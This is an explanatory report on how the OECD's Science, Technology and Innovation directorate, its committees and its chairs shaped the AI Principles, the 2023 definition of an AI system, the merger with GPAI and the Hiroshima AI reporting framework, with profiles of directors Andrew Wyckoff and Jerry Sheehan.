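# The OECD's Science, Technology and Innovation Directors and Their Work on AI

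## How the OECD makes AI policy and who chairs its committees

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a Paris-based intergovernmental organisation with 38 member countries, most of them rich democracies. Its members use it to compare policies, collect statistics and agree on common standards in fields from tax to chemical safety. In May 2019 they adopted the first intergovernmental standard on artificial intelligence, the Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, better known as the AI Principles. Most OECD staff who work on AI are in the Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation (STI), which Andrew Wyckoff directed from 2009 to 2023 and Jerry Sheehan has directed since.

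Governments vote on OECD texts such as the AI Principles. The two directors had no vote because they belonged to the permanent staff, known as the Secretariat, who do research, write drafts and bring people together. How much a director can decide therefore depends largely on what happens to a text before governments vote on it.

### The Council, the committees and the Secretariat

The OECD's top body is the Council, where each member country has one representative and the European Union also has a seat. The Secretary-General, who heads the Secretariat, chairs the Council. Once a year, ministers meet there in place of the ambassadors. The OECD's *Organisational structure* counts more than 300 committees, working parties and similar bodies below the Council. A Secretariat of more than 3,500 people serves them all.

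The Digital Policy Committee, whose delegates come from national governments, handles the OECD's work on AI policy. It began as the Committee for Information, Computer and Communications Policy, which a Council resolution set up in April 1982 (OECD, 2024). Its name has changed several times. It was the Committee on Digital Economy Policy for most of the period when AI became important, and it has had its present name since 2024. In January 2026 it had five subsidiary bodies, including the Working Party on AI Governance (AIGO), according to the OECD's online guide to its bodies.

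### What a Recommendation commits a government to

The Council's two main kinds of act are Decisions, which are legally binding on every member that does not abstain, and Recommendations, which are not legally binding. In the notes to its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the OECD describes Recommendations as a "political commitment", with an expectation that the governments that sign up "will do their best" to carry them out.

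Lawyers call this soft law, meaning rules that governments agree on without giving them legal force. A government that ignores the AI Principles will not face a court or a fine, and even a binding Decision has no penalty behind it. Instituto Talanoa, a Brazilian policy institute, wrote in *Enhancing Brazil's environmental regulatory effectiveness* (2023) that OECD instruments carry only the weight of peer pressure. That pressure comes from publishing how each country performs next to the others.

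The verbs in the AI text fit this. The Council "recommends" that governments promote the principles, "calls on" companies and other AI actors to do the same, and "invites" countries outside the OECD to join. It "instructs" only its own Digital Policy Committee.

The Recommendation is not legally binding, but parts of it can become binding law elsewhere. In its five-year review of the Recommendation, the OECD (2024) reported that the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI had both adopted its updated definition of an "AI system". In the EU, that definition now helps determine which products fall under a regulation that carries fines. The OECD also counted 46 adherents at the end of 2023, the 38 members plus Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine, and found that 41 of them had a national AI strategy. The shared legal definition is stronger evidence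 of the OECD's influence than the strategies, since many governments would have written a strategy anyway.

### One proposal, from draft to adoption

The 2024 revision of the AI Principles is a good case to follow, because the OECD left a fairly complete paper trail.

When the Council adopted the Recommendation in 2019, it told the committee to report back within five years on whether the text was working and still relevant. In December 2023, the government delegates in the AIGO working party received a questionnaire about difficulties in applying the principles and about the main opportunities and risks of advanced AI models. The questions on advanced models came from a survey for the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies that was running its own process on generative AI at the time.

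Staff have the most influence when they are drafting. The *Swiss OECD Chart* (2025), the Swiss Delegation to the OECD's guide to who does what in the organisation, lists the Secretariat's function as "Analysis and Proposals". Whoever prepares the analysis chooses much of the evidence and usually the first wording, and most delegates will respond to a draft rather than write a competing one, though they can strike out any line of it.

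The working party came next. Its members are mainly the national officials in charge of AI policy, and they can rewrite a draft or send it back but cannot adopt it. In this case they concluded in a report that the Recommendation was "fit for purpose overall", and they also proposed a set of amendments.

The Digital Policy Committee then had to adopt the proposal as its own, because the Council acts on AI "on the proposal of" that committee. The committee's delegates can amend a text again or decline to send it to the Council. Other OECD committees may also want to be consulted. In 2019 the digital committee consulted several of them before it approved the original draft at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March.

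The report went to the Council last, on 24 April 2024, and ministers adopted the revised text on 3 May. Under Article 6 of the OECD's founding convention, which the legal database Tax-Fin-Lex reproduces, each member has one vote, and Recommendations need the "mutual agreement of all the Members" unless the members unanimously choose another method for a special case. One government can therefore block a text by voting no. A government that dislikes a text but does not want to block it can abstain, in which case the Recommendation applies to the other members.

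The veto affects drafting long before the Council meets. If a delegate in the working party says that her government cannot accept a paragraph, everyone knows that her ambassador could block the whole text later. It makes sense to fix the paragraph early, and even more sense for the Secretariat not to write it at all. This limits the staff's drafting power, though an outsider would rarely see it because the contested sentence never appears.

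Governments can act quickly when they agree. The committee and the working party met in a joint session on the new definition of an AI system on 16 October 2023, and the Council adopted the result 23 days later, on 8 November. The original Recommendation took about a year from when the committee decided to convene experts.

Less important documents need only a committee's approval. The memorandum explaining the new definition, for example, received the committee's approval in December 2023. Delegates also have to approve much of what looks like ordinary research. One Secretariat paper (OECD, 2025) opens with a notice that the Digital Policy Committee and the committee on industry "approved and declassified" it on 20 November 2025. Such papers remain internal until delegates do this.

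### Directors, division heads and elected chairs

The Secretary-General, Mathias Cormann of Australia, heads the Secretariat. Below him are several deputy secretaries-general, each responsible for a group of directorates. The deputy post covering STI was vacant in February 2025, according to the Swiss chart. Each directorate has a director, then one or more deputy directors, then heads of division, who manage the analysts.

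Wyckoff held each of these posts in STI, so his career shows what they involve. According to his CV, published by the Washington think tank Brookings as *Andrew W. Wyckoff*, he ran the division for information, computer and communications policy from 2005 to 2008. Its staff analysed policy on privacy, cybersecurity and broadcasting, and prepared a ministerial meeting in Seoul. As deputy director for two months at the end of 2008, he managed the budget, advised on key personnel decisions and ran a large project on innovation strategy. As director, he led the directorate and represented the OECD at the G7 and the G20 on science and digital policy.

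When he left in 2023, STI had 200 staff and an annual budget of 20 million euros. It supported six committees, 11 technical working parties and two hosted entities, one of them the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), a separate grouping of governments that later merged with the OECD's AI work. Besides AI, STI's staff covered many other subjects, including consumer protection, industrial policy and science funding.

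The committee chairs are outside this hierarchy. The delegates elect each chair, a national official who keeps a job at home and does not work for the OECD. Vice-chairs and a small steering group called the bureau, all from other governments, share the work. In July 2026, for example, the OECD (2026) announced that its Committee on Financial Markets had chosen an assistant governor of the Bank of Japan as chair, with vice-chairs from the Bank of Italy and the Australian securities regulator.

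A chair presides over meetings, looks for wording that everyone can accept, and speaks for the committee in public. The chair has standing because governments chose them, while the director has the staff and the budget. Neither can give the other orders. The chair relies on the Secretariat to write texts, and officials who want a text adopted need a chair willing to push for it.

### The two bodies called AIGO

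The OECD has used the name AIGO for two different groups, which causes a fair amount of confusion.

The 2018 expert group was temporary and informal. The digital committee agreed to form it in May 2018 to work out what AI principles should contain. It had more than 50 members and met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. Its members included officials from member governments, people from IBM, Microsoft and DeepMind, trade unionists, privacy campaigners, and Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI. Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which have no vote in the Council, also had people in the group. The committee's delegates drew on the experts' final paper to write the draft Recommendation.

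The committee created the AIGO working party as a permanent, official body in March 2022 by promoting an informal panel on national AI policies that had been running since February 2020. Despite its name, the working party did not grow directly out of the 2018 group. Member governments nominate its delegates. According to the OECD's page on the working party, its job is to oversee and direct the committee's programme on AI, including work on how countries apply the AI Principles.

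### The network of experts

That panel was part of the OECD.AI Network of Experts, known as ONE AI. The committee liked the 2018 group's work and agreed in July 2019 to set up a standing version, which first met in early 2020. By 2024 it had more than 350 members, according to the OECD. The OECD does not pay the members, who work in expert groups on particular subjects. These groups meet for about 90 minutes every six to eight weeks, mostly by video call.

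Most group members are nominated. Each member country can nominate two experts per group, as can each of four recognised stakeholder bodies, which represent business, trade unions, civil society and internet engineers. The European Commission also nominates people. The group's co-chairs decide whether to invite each nominee, and membership lasts a year at a time.

The Secretariat has far more freedom with these groups than anywhere else in the system. Under the OECD's terms of reference, staff select each group's co-chairs after consulting member countries and relevant experts. They can invite specialists to fill gaps, with the co-chairs' approval, and they help decide each year which members stay. If a group cannot reach full consensus, "rough consensus" is enough, which can mean as few as half the participants plus one. If the group cannot reach that either, the Secretariat may still use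 the discussion in a report, provided it stays neutral about the disagreement.

These expert groups cannot take decisions or issue guidance in the OECD's name. Their proposals have to go through the working party and the committee before they become OECD policy. A director can influence who takes part and what they discuss, which probably matters most on new subjects, where governments have not yet formed a position.

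### The people in the chair

Wonki Min, a vice-minister at Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT, chaired both the 2018 expert group and the digital committee when it took up the group's proposal for the AI Principles. Having the same chair for both bodies made a quick result easier to reach.

The committee elected Yoichi Iida of Japan as chair in November 2019. Iida had made his career in the Japanese communications ministry and had worked in the OECD Secretariat's information and communications division in the early 1990s. In an interview for the Polish foreign ministry's *Inside the OECD* (2022), he called the chairmanship a "dream come true" and described the OECD as the major "knowledge partner" of the G7 and G20.

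According to his Asia Tech x Singapore conference biography, *Yoichi Iida*, Iida chaired the G20 task force that produced the G20 AI Principles in 2019, drawing them from the OECD's, and in 2023 led the G7 working group on the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of commitments for developers of advanced AI. He held both roles as a Japanese official, in years when Japan held the presidency of the group concerned. No STI director could have chaired either negotiation. Much of what a committee chair can do for an OECD text seems to come from his post in his own government.

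Iida's public remarks as chair have been mostly about access. At the Internet Governance Forum in Norway on 25 June 2025, he said that the benefits of AI remain uneven, and that many countries lack the infrastructure, skills and policy frameworks to share in them while being more exposed to risks such as the replacement of human tasks (transcript: Digital Watch, *Open Forum #58 Collaborating for Trustworthy AI an OECD Toolkit*, 2025). He was introducing a panel on a toolkit to help governments put the AI Principles into practice, a project that Costa Rica had started. He stayed close to positions the members already shared; a chair who campaigned for one side would have trouble getting 38 governments to agree.

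Juraj Čorba, a senior expert on digital regulation at Slovakia's informatisation ministry, chaired the AIGO working party in 2024. He was also co-chair of GPAI, according to the OECD conference page *Juraj Čorba*. He had led Slovakia's expert-level negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention, the two legal texts that adopted the OECD's definition of an AI system. An older OECD profile lists him as a member of the working party while those talks were still going on. Having the same officials work on both OECD policy and legal negotiations is one plausible way for a non-binding OECD definition to get into binding law without the Secretariat having to persuade anyone.

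It is unconfirmed whether Iida and Čorba still hold their chairs in December 2026.

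## Andrew Wyckoff and the AI Principles, 2009 to 2023

Andrew Wyckoff came to AI policy through economic statistics. In the early 1980s he was a research assistant and programmer at Brookings, working on a database that tracked which American businesses created and destroyed jobs. After a master's degree in public policy at Harvard, he joined the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), an agency that advised the US Congress on technology. He moved to the OECD in 1990 to run a unit that compiled industrial statistics. In October 1994 he returned to the OTA to manage 40 people and 13 studies on subjects such as data encryption and wireless telephony.

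The OTA closed a year later. According to the CV that Brookings publishes, the agency became a target for elimination shortly after Wyckoff arrived. He joined the effort to save it, helped plan for smaller budgets, and finally took part in shutting it down. Its expertise had not protected it from the legislators who funded it, and OECD staff depend on their member governments in much the same way.

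Wyckoff returned to Paris in November 1995 and worked on electronic commerce, including a meeting of 30 ministers in Ottawa. From 1999 to 2005 he ran STI's statistics division, and then its digital policy division. He became director in July 2009 and retired in July 2023.

### How AI reached the agenda

In the slides for his 2023 talk *Approaches to AI Regulation and Global Governance*, Wyckoff traced the OECD's work on AI to a 2016 meeting of G7 digital ministers in Takamatsu, Japan. Japan, which held the G7 presidency, proposed discussing guidelines for AI research and development. The slides link an annex on those guidelines to funding for OECD work.

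STI held a Technology Foresight Forum on AI the same year and a conference called "AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies" in 2017. The experts there agreed that AI needed national and international policy frameworks. Wyckoff later credited the conference with preparing the ground for the 2018 expert group and for the OECD's 2019 book *AI in Society*.

The directorate's work on AI was also part of a larger project, Going Digital, which began in 2017. The project brought departments across the OECD together to study the digital transformation in two-year phases, starting with a broad assessment and narrowing to subjects such as AI and data governance. Brookings' profile of Wyckoff lists the AI Principles among the project's results.

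The G7 returned to AI in 2017 under Italy's presidency, saying in a statement that it looked forward to more work "supported by the OECD". So when the digital committee agreed to convene experts in May 2018, the staff had two years of material and written backing from seven large members.

It is hard to say how much of this was Wyckoff's doing. He ran the directorate that held the events and supplied the analysis, but Japan had asked for the work. In 2023 Japan awarded him the Order of the Rising Sun for promoting digital economy policy "and other policies of Japan through the OECD", according to his CV. A director can probably add a new subject to the agenda most easily when a member government already wants it there.

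The expert group, under its Korean chair Wonki Min, met twice in Paris, once at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and once at the World Government Summit in Dubai. The committee turned the group's work into a draft Recommendation, which ministers adopted on 22 May 2019. Six countries outside the OECD, which then had 36 members, also signed up.

### What the 2019 Principles contain

The Recommendation has two halves. The first half contains five values-based principles, aimed mostly at "AI actors", meaning the organisations and people that build, deploy or operate AI systems:

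1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. AI should benefit people and the planet, for example by extending human abilities, reducing inequalities and protecting the environment.
2. Human-centred values and fairness. AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including privacy, non-discrimination and labour rights, and should have safeguards such as the capacity for a human to decide.
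3. Transparency and explainability. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and anyone it harms should get enough plain information to challenge the outcome.
4. Robustness, security and safety. Systems should work properly under normal use and foreseeable misuse, without "unreasonable safety risk". AI actors should keep data and decisions traceable and manage risks at every stage of a system's life.
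5. Accountability. AI actors should answer for the proper functioning of their systems and for respecting the other four principles.

The second half contains five recommendations to governments. Governments should invest in AI research and development, including open datasets, and foster a digital ecosystem, which covers infrastructure and ways of sharing data safely. They should adopt policies that help AI move from research into use, such as letting developers test systems under controlled conditions. They should train workers and support people who lose their jobs. Finally, they should cooperate internationally, including on technical standards.

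These recommendations are mostly about promoting AI. On regulation, the 2019 text recommends that governments review their rules "to encourage innovation and competition for trustworthy AI", but it does not recommend that they pass an AI law.

The following month, at their summit in Osaka, the G20 leaders welcomed a set of G20 AI Principles drawn from the OECD's. They supported the five values-based principles but only took note of the five recommendations to governments, which in diplomatic language falls well short of agreeing to them. Even so, China and Russia, which are not OECD members, joined in welcoming the principles.

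### What governments left open

Much of the agreement depended on qualifiers. Four of the five values-based principles qualify what AI actors should do with the phrase "consistent with the state of art". Safeguards and disclosures should also be "appropriate to the context". In the second half, governments "should consider" public investment, and the phrase "as appropriate" qualifies the advice on sharing knowledge, scaling up tests and reviewing regulation.

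The AI Principles contain no threshold for an unreasonable risk, no list of uses that governments should ban, and no rule about when a human must make the final decision. They also do not specify who checks whether a company has complied. A government could sign them whether it planned strict AI legislation or wanted no new legislation.

The principles were also vague because the OECD wanted a standard flexible enough "to stand the test of time" in a fast-moving field. Technical thresholds written in 2019 would have become outdated. But principles this general give little guidance about any particular system.

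### Did a non-binding text change anything?

A sceptic could say that principles this loose only describe what governments and companies would have done anyway. The OECD's 2021 report on implementation, which collected what governments were doing under the five recommendations, does little to show that the principles caused any of it. The later count of national strategies has the same weakness. Canada, for example, launched its national AI strategy in 2017, two years before the OECD adopted the principles.

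The content of the principles is not a reliable way to trace their influence either. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025), an essay Wyckoff co-wrote after leaving the OECD, cites a study that identified 200 sets of AI principles and guidelines from organisations of all kinds, and other research that found considerable overlap between such documents. If a national law requires fairness or transparency, its drafters could have taken the idea from many sources other than the OECD.

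Wyckoff said in The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*, an undated interview that seems to be from 2022, that the OECD principles had informed the EU's AI Act and work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The EU and NIST definitions of an AI system support both claims. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, defined an AI system as software that can produce outputs such as "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for "a given set of human-defined objectives". Both phrases are in the OECD's 2019 definition. NIST adapted the definition in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 from the OECD's.

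The EU took the AI Act's definition of an AI system from the OECD Recommendation. Technical staff and outside experts had an obvious advantage over diplomats in drafting that part of the text. The EU designed the Act's bans, compliance checks and fines itself, and they have no counterpart in the Recommendation.

### The 2022 framework for classifying AI systems

The OECD's definition of AI covers both film recommendations and criminal-sentencing recommendations. Wyckoff told The Innovator that policy should not treat the two the same, and the directorate built a classification framework to help governments tell them apart. He presented it on 22 March 2022 in *OECD work to operationalise trustworthy AI*. The framework has five dimensions: people and planet, economic context, data and input, AI model, and task and output.

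To see how it works, take a hypothetical system that estimates for a judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend.

Under people and planet, a regulator would record who uses the system and whom it affects. The user is a judge, a professional but probably not an expert in AI. The system affects the defendant, who cannot opt out and whose liberty is at stake. The regulator would also ask whether the defendant has any means of redress. Under economic context, the sector is criminal justice, a critical public function, and the scale could range from a pilot in one court to nationwide use.

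The data dimension covers where the information comes from, whether it identifies people, and whether it suits the purpose. Here it would be personal data from police and court records. Its suitability is doubtful, because an arrest record partly reflects where the police were looking. Under the AI model dimension, the regulator would note whether people wrote the system's rules, the system learned them from data, or both. This affects how well anyone can explain a score to the defendant. For the last dimension, task and output, the regulator would record that the system makes a forecast and a human acts on it. Its autonomy would therefore be classed as low, although a judge who always follows the score gives the system more influence over the decision than that classification suggests.

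A film recommender might use a very similar model to make a very similar kind of prediction from past behaviour. The two systems differ mostly in the first two dimensions, and a law that regulated AI by technique alone would miss that difference. The framework also matches each dimension to the people involved, such as data collectors, developers and operators, which helps a regulator work out whom to question.

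The classification does not by itself determine how risky a system is. In March 2022 Wyckoff listed a risk assessment framework among the next steps, along with testing the criteria on more real systems. His slides sketched a procedure for each stage of a system's life: define the relevant principles and the people concerned, assess the risks, mitigate them in proportion, monitor the results, and then verify them, for example through an audit. The assessment was meant to cover risks to society as well as to individuals, since many small risks can add up to a large one.

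### Wyckoff's views on jobs, risk and the G7

As director, Wyckoff mostly talked about evidence and making national rules compatible. He told The Innovator that data from the previous ten years did not show an overall fall in employment or wages in occupations exposed to AI. That evidence predates generative AI, so it is of little use for judging the systems of 2026. He was more worried about firms falling behind, since only about 7% to 10% had adopted AI, and he thought the gap might be adding to inequality.

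Wyckoff gave everyday examples of how AI could cause harm. Software that monitors employees might classify someone who looks away from the screen to read a report as not working, or misinterpret a pregnant woman's frequent bathroom breaks. He also wanted a global tracker of AI incidents, because he saw a difference between discussing hypothetical risks and documenting what was happening.

On 4 July 2023, in the month he retired, Wyckoff told a summit on AI and democracy in Vienna that people often underestimate the G7 as a place to govern AI. He argued that it included the big democratic AI powers and connected working-level officials to national leaders. He added that the OECD gave it continuity between presidencies and allowed seven governments to influence many more. The one drawback he listed was a "skewed, Western view of the world" without China or the Global South, which is a large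 omission for a body meant to govern a global technology. Wyckoff was also recommending an arrangement in which his own organisation did much of the work, although he had seen it produce the AI Principles.

Ten weeks later, on 11 September 2023, he gave a talk in Geneva called *Navigating the way forward on International AI Governance* (2023). Generative AI had led to calls for an international regulatory framework, partly to protect against what many people saw as existential risks. According to the abstract, such a framework might be ideal but would need new international organisations, and the way AI was developing and geopolitics made it very unlikely to happen soon. Wyckoff therefore proposed an interim "Plan B", which the abstract does not describe.

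### The case for a network

In February 2025, Wyckoff made his fullest public argument for an alternative to a central AI regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. He wrote it with Cameron Kerry and Joshua Meltzer of Brookings and Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, following his own 2024 essay on GPAI. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had called for a body of this kind, as had OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever.

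Kerry and colleagues argue that AI governance has to adapt quickly and draw on expertise that no single body has, because developers understand little about how their own models work and the models keep changing after release. They also argue that the United States and China are competing over AI, and that the more countries a forum includes, the less its members agree on. In their view, smaller groups of like-minded governments can go further, and others can join later.

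They then compare governance to the internet, which has no central governing body and keeps working when one part fails. In their view, several institutions working on the same problem may duplicate each other's work, but they also amount to natural experiments, some of which will succeed. They concede that the internet's openness also helped harmful material spread and that engineers had to add security later. Another weakness of the comparison is that computers on a network follow common protocols, while governments often do not.

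Their best evidence is the history Wyckoff had lived through. Japan raised AI at the G7 in 2016, the OECD turned the idea into principles, and the G20 and dozens of other governments adopted them. In 2023 the G7 produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI within months of starting work, almost certainly faster than a treaty organisation would have.

The obvious objection is that a network cannot compel anyone. Everything in that history was voluntary, so a developer could have ignored all of it without breaking a rule. The essay does not address this objection directly. Its closest answer is that G7 countries have "clear jurisdiction" over many of the companies that matter. On this view, the network supplies shared definitions and evidence, while enforcement comes from national or EU law. A central body would have the same problem, since it could inspect American or Chinese laboratories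 only if those two governments allowed it.

This answer works only if governments use their powers, and it does not cover Chinese developers, who are outside the G7's jurisdiction. Brookings and the Brussels centre also receive money from large AI companies. Both disclose this funding and say it does not influence their findings. The companies' interests are not all the same on this issue, though, since OpenAI's founders wanted the central regulator.

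### Wyckoff's work in 2026

Wyckoff still supports the Forum for Cooperation on AI, which Brookings runs with the Brussels centre. According to Brookings, the forum brings together officials from seven governments and experts from industry, civil society and universities. In August 2026 he co-wrote its report on a July meeting, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Brookings, 2026).

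The events it describes complicate the idea of a single network of networks. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. Speakers at the forum noted that no Western country had signed. The United States was building Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories concerned with supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Several participants feared that the two together would deepen a division into rival camps. The remarks are anonymous, so none can be attributed to Wyckoff.

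The same report contains evidence on whether governments will use their jurisdiction. A US executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release, and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Yet the participants also discussed a US government hold on the release of Fable 5, an Anthropic model, so Washington can evidently stop a developer. Many Pax Silica signatories responded by seeking reassurance that they would keep their access to American models, which suggests that the hold was a national decision in which the network had little part.

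Wyckoff was one of 19 contributors to *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?* (2026), which Brookings published on 23 September. Brookings' *Artificial Intelligence* page also lists him as a co-author of a 16 October article on how countries evaluate AI models.

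## Jerry Sheehan and Audrey Plonk, 2023 to 2026

Jerry Sheehan succeeded Wyckoff in July 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. His field was open science (giving the public access to research papers and data), not AI. He had been deputy director for policy and external affairs at the US National Library of Medicine. The library's notice of his departure, *Jerry Sheehan, Deputy Director of Policy and External Affairs* (2023), mentions his work on policies for sharing genomic data and opening up government-funded research.

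Sheehan's earlier career overlapped with Wyckoff's. He studied electrical engineering and technology policy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked for the Office of Technology Assessment, and was a senior economist at the OECD from 2000 to 2006. He also served twice in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to his OECD biography, he once chaired the OECD's working party on innovation and technology policy. So he had written drafts as a staff member and had also sat among the delegates who can reject them.

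Audrey Plonk, his deputy for digital policy, worked on malicious software and the protection of critical infrastructure at STI in 2007. She then spent more than ten years at Intel, where she led a team covering AI, self-driving cars and other policy issues and advised the company on China. She returned to STI in 2019 to head its Digital Economy Policy Division. Her OECD biography credits her with a ministerial meeting in 2022 and a declaration on government access to personal data held by companies.

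Sheehan is responsible for the whole directorate, including science and industrial policy. Plonk is one of two deputy directors. According to the OECD, she oversees data governance, AI and emerging technologies, online safety, and connectivity, so the AI staff fall within her portfolio. The OECD still named Sheehan as director in July 2026, and a conference programme listed Plonk as deputy director in March 2026. Whether both still hold these posts in December 2026 is unconfirmed.

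### The new definition of an AI system

Sheehan had been director for four months when the Council adopted a new definition of an AI system on 8 November 2023. The EU was finishing its AI Act at the time, and CR-online's *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence* reported that the Act was expected to include the new wording. If the OECD had adopted the definition much later, it would probably have missed the best chance of getting it into law.

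The table compares the two versions.

| 2019 wording | 2023 wording | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | Developers do not write down every objective of a system that learns from data. A chatbot's behaviour comes largely from examples and human ratings. |
| No mention of inference | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Inference helps separate AI from software that only carries out fixed instructions. |
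| "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | "Content" makes it clear that the definition covers text, images and other products of generative AI. |
| "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" | Events online are real too, so "physical" is a clearer opposite of "virtual". |
| "varying levels of autonomy" | "levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" | Some systems keep changing after release, for example when speech recognition adjusts to a user's voice. |

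The first change matters most for the law. Under the old wording, a developer could have argued that the definition did not apply because nobody had defined the objective behind a particular chatbot answer, but the new wording makes that argument much harder.

The drawback is that the definition is very broad. Under it, systems "vary" in autonomy and adaptiveness, but neither has a minimum, so a model that never changes after release can still count, and a fairly simple statistical model might too. Legislators who use the definition have to decide which of these systems to regulate.

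In an interview with Japan SPOTLIGHT, a policy magazine, on 28 March 2024, Sheehan contrasted AI with word processors and spreadsheets, which cannot learn over time. He said that the OECD had updated its definition of AI partly because of generative AI.

### What the 2024 revision added

The revision that ministers adopted on 3 May 2024 kept all five values-based principles and all five recommendations to governments. Its additions mostly concern problems that generative AI had made more urgent:

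- AI actors should address misinformation and disinformation that AI amplifies, while respecting freedom of expression.
- Their safeguards should cover deliberate and accidental misuse, as well as uses outside a system's intended purpose.
- People should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways.
- AI actors should give clearer information about what their systems can and cannot do.
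- Companies should behave responsibly throughout a system's life and work with their suppliers and users to manage risks.
- Governments should work together to make their AI rules interoperable, meaning that a company can comply in several countries without starting again in each.

The text also now refers explicitly to environmental sustainability.

The provision on overriding and decommissioning comes closer than the rest of the Principles to addressing the worry that people could lose control of an AI system. But it is as vague as the 2019 text, and does not specify who should be able to switch a system off, how quickly, or how to test that the mechanism works.

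The Secretariat had already published a report in 2023 on making approaches to AI risk management interoperable. On 4 April 2024, Sheehan and his colleague Karine Perset presented OECD slides with a warning that fragmented rules would mean legal complexity and high costs for businesses. A month later, interoperability was in the Recommendation. This looks like staff influence, though governments whose companies sell abroad had their own reasons to want interoperability.

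### GPAI's troubles and the merger

GPAI began as a Canadian plan for an international panel on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. France joined Canada in promoting it. Wyckoff's *A new institution for governing AI?* (Brookings, 2024) describes how the plan changed. At the G7's 2019 summit in Biarritz, every member except the United States supported it. The United States joined in 2020, partly to shape the new body and partly to build a coalition to isolate China. The Trump administration did not want a name that recalled the climate panel, so the International Panel on AI became the Global Partnership on AI. The United States also favoured having the OECD host it, with the AI Principles as its foundation.

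GPAI started in 2020 with 15 members and had 29 by 2024. Wyckoff called this growth GPAI's clearest success. GPAI's work went less well, and in July 2024 the members agreed in New Delhi to merge it with the OECD's work on AI. The merged body kept the GPAI name and included the 38 OECD members and six other countries: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore.

Wyckoff blamed GPAI's difficulties on its structure, its budget and its mission, and predicted that the merger would solve all three. He was not a neutral judge, because the directorate he had led until 2023 was taking GPAI over. He wrote in September 2024, two months after the merger, so there was no evidence yet of how it was working.

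Under the original structure, centres in Montreal and Paris organised the expert working groups, so two countries oversaw all the substantive work. Other members felt little ownership, and even the OECD had no clear way to contribute. This had changed a good deal by February 2026, when ministers from Singapore and Korea chaired the GPAI Council's meeting in New Delhi and the OECD Secretariat reported on the work plan. The Montreal and Paris centres still exist, along with one in Tokyo, but at the meeting they only gave an update on pilot projects and work with young people.

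The co-chairs' statement, GPAI (2026), describes the partnership as a place where countries meet "on equal footing". That equality does not extend to the OECD Council. India and Singapore can help shape a proposal in GPAI, but they cannot vote on whether the Council adopts it as a Recommendation.

GPAI had attracted members by suggesting that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind, and governments found it nearly impossible to give money to centres that belonged to another government. The uncertain funding led to frequent staff turnover. The merger gives GPAI access to the OECD's mix of regular dues and voluntary contributions, which should be steadier. Wyckoff thought a new international body needed at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. The co-chairs gave no budget figures in 2026, so it is unclear whether GPAI's work receives that much.

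Many of the experts had joined GPAI expecting to recommend policy. Governments, including the United States and some large European countries, wanted them to produce practical tools and leave policy to officials. The merger settled this mostly in the governments' favour. The 2026 work plan includes a catalogue of tools, a policy toolkit, data on computing capacity, and studies of agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Experts can now influence policy because they meet with the AIGO working party, but government delegates control what happens next. Much of this work is also ordinary OECD work, so it is hard to tell what GPAI itself contributes.

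Malta and Saudi Arabia joined GPAI in February 2026, raising the number of countries from 44 to 46. The co-chairs say GPAI wants to expand on the basis of shared values. Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, fits awkwardly in a partnership whose founding principles include democratic values. Its admission suggests that GPAI now gives considerable weight to broad membership.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

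In October 2023 the G7 issued a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. It lists 11 actions, such as identifying risks, reporting publicly on a system's limits and investing in security. In the Trento Declaration of 15 March 2024, G7 ministers gave the OECD the task of developing a way to find out whether companies were following the code.

Less than two weeks later, Sheehan told Japan SPOTLIGHT that his staff were already thinking about how companies could show that they complied with the code, whichever country they operated in. The G7 set the goal, but much depended on the framework's design, including what companies would have to disclose and whether anyone would check their disclosures. The staff developed the framework with a task force of outside organisations and piloted it in the summer of 2024. According to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline from the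 advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy, 20 organisations from 10 countries took part in the pilot. The OECD launched the framework on 7 February 2025.

Companies answered 39 questions in the first version. They described how they identify and test for risks, secure their systems, inform users about capabilities and limits, and assign responsibility internally. They also explained how they label AI-generated content, what safety research they support, and what they do to spread the benefits of AI. The OECD publishes each answer in full under the company's name.

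The OECD had published 60 reports from about 44 organisations by 19 November 2026, 25 in 2025 and 35 in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft reported in both years. Consultancies, a French public transport operator and a Korean preparatory school also reported, but Meta and xAI did not. Chinese developers cannot take part because organisations must be in a country that belongs to the OECD or GPAI or has signed up to the AI Principles.

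Companies are supposed to report every year, but only 16 of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had published a new report by late November 2026. Amazon and SoftBank were among the nine that had not, although both had pledged to complete the new version.

#### How much the reports reveal

The Secretariat checks that the organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question, and that its links work. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". They can ask for supporting information that is not public, and can remove a company from the list if it gave inaccurate information or acted inconsistently with its report. But because staff don't routinely check the substance, someone else would usually have to discover the problem first.

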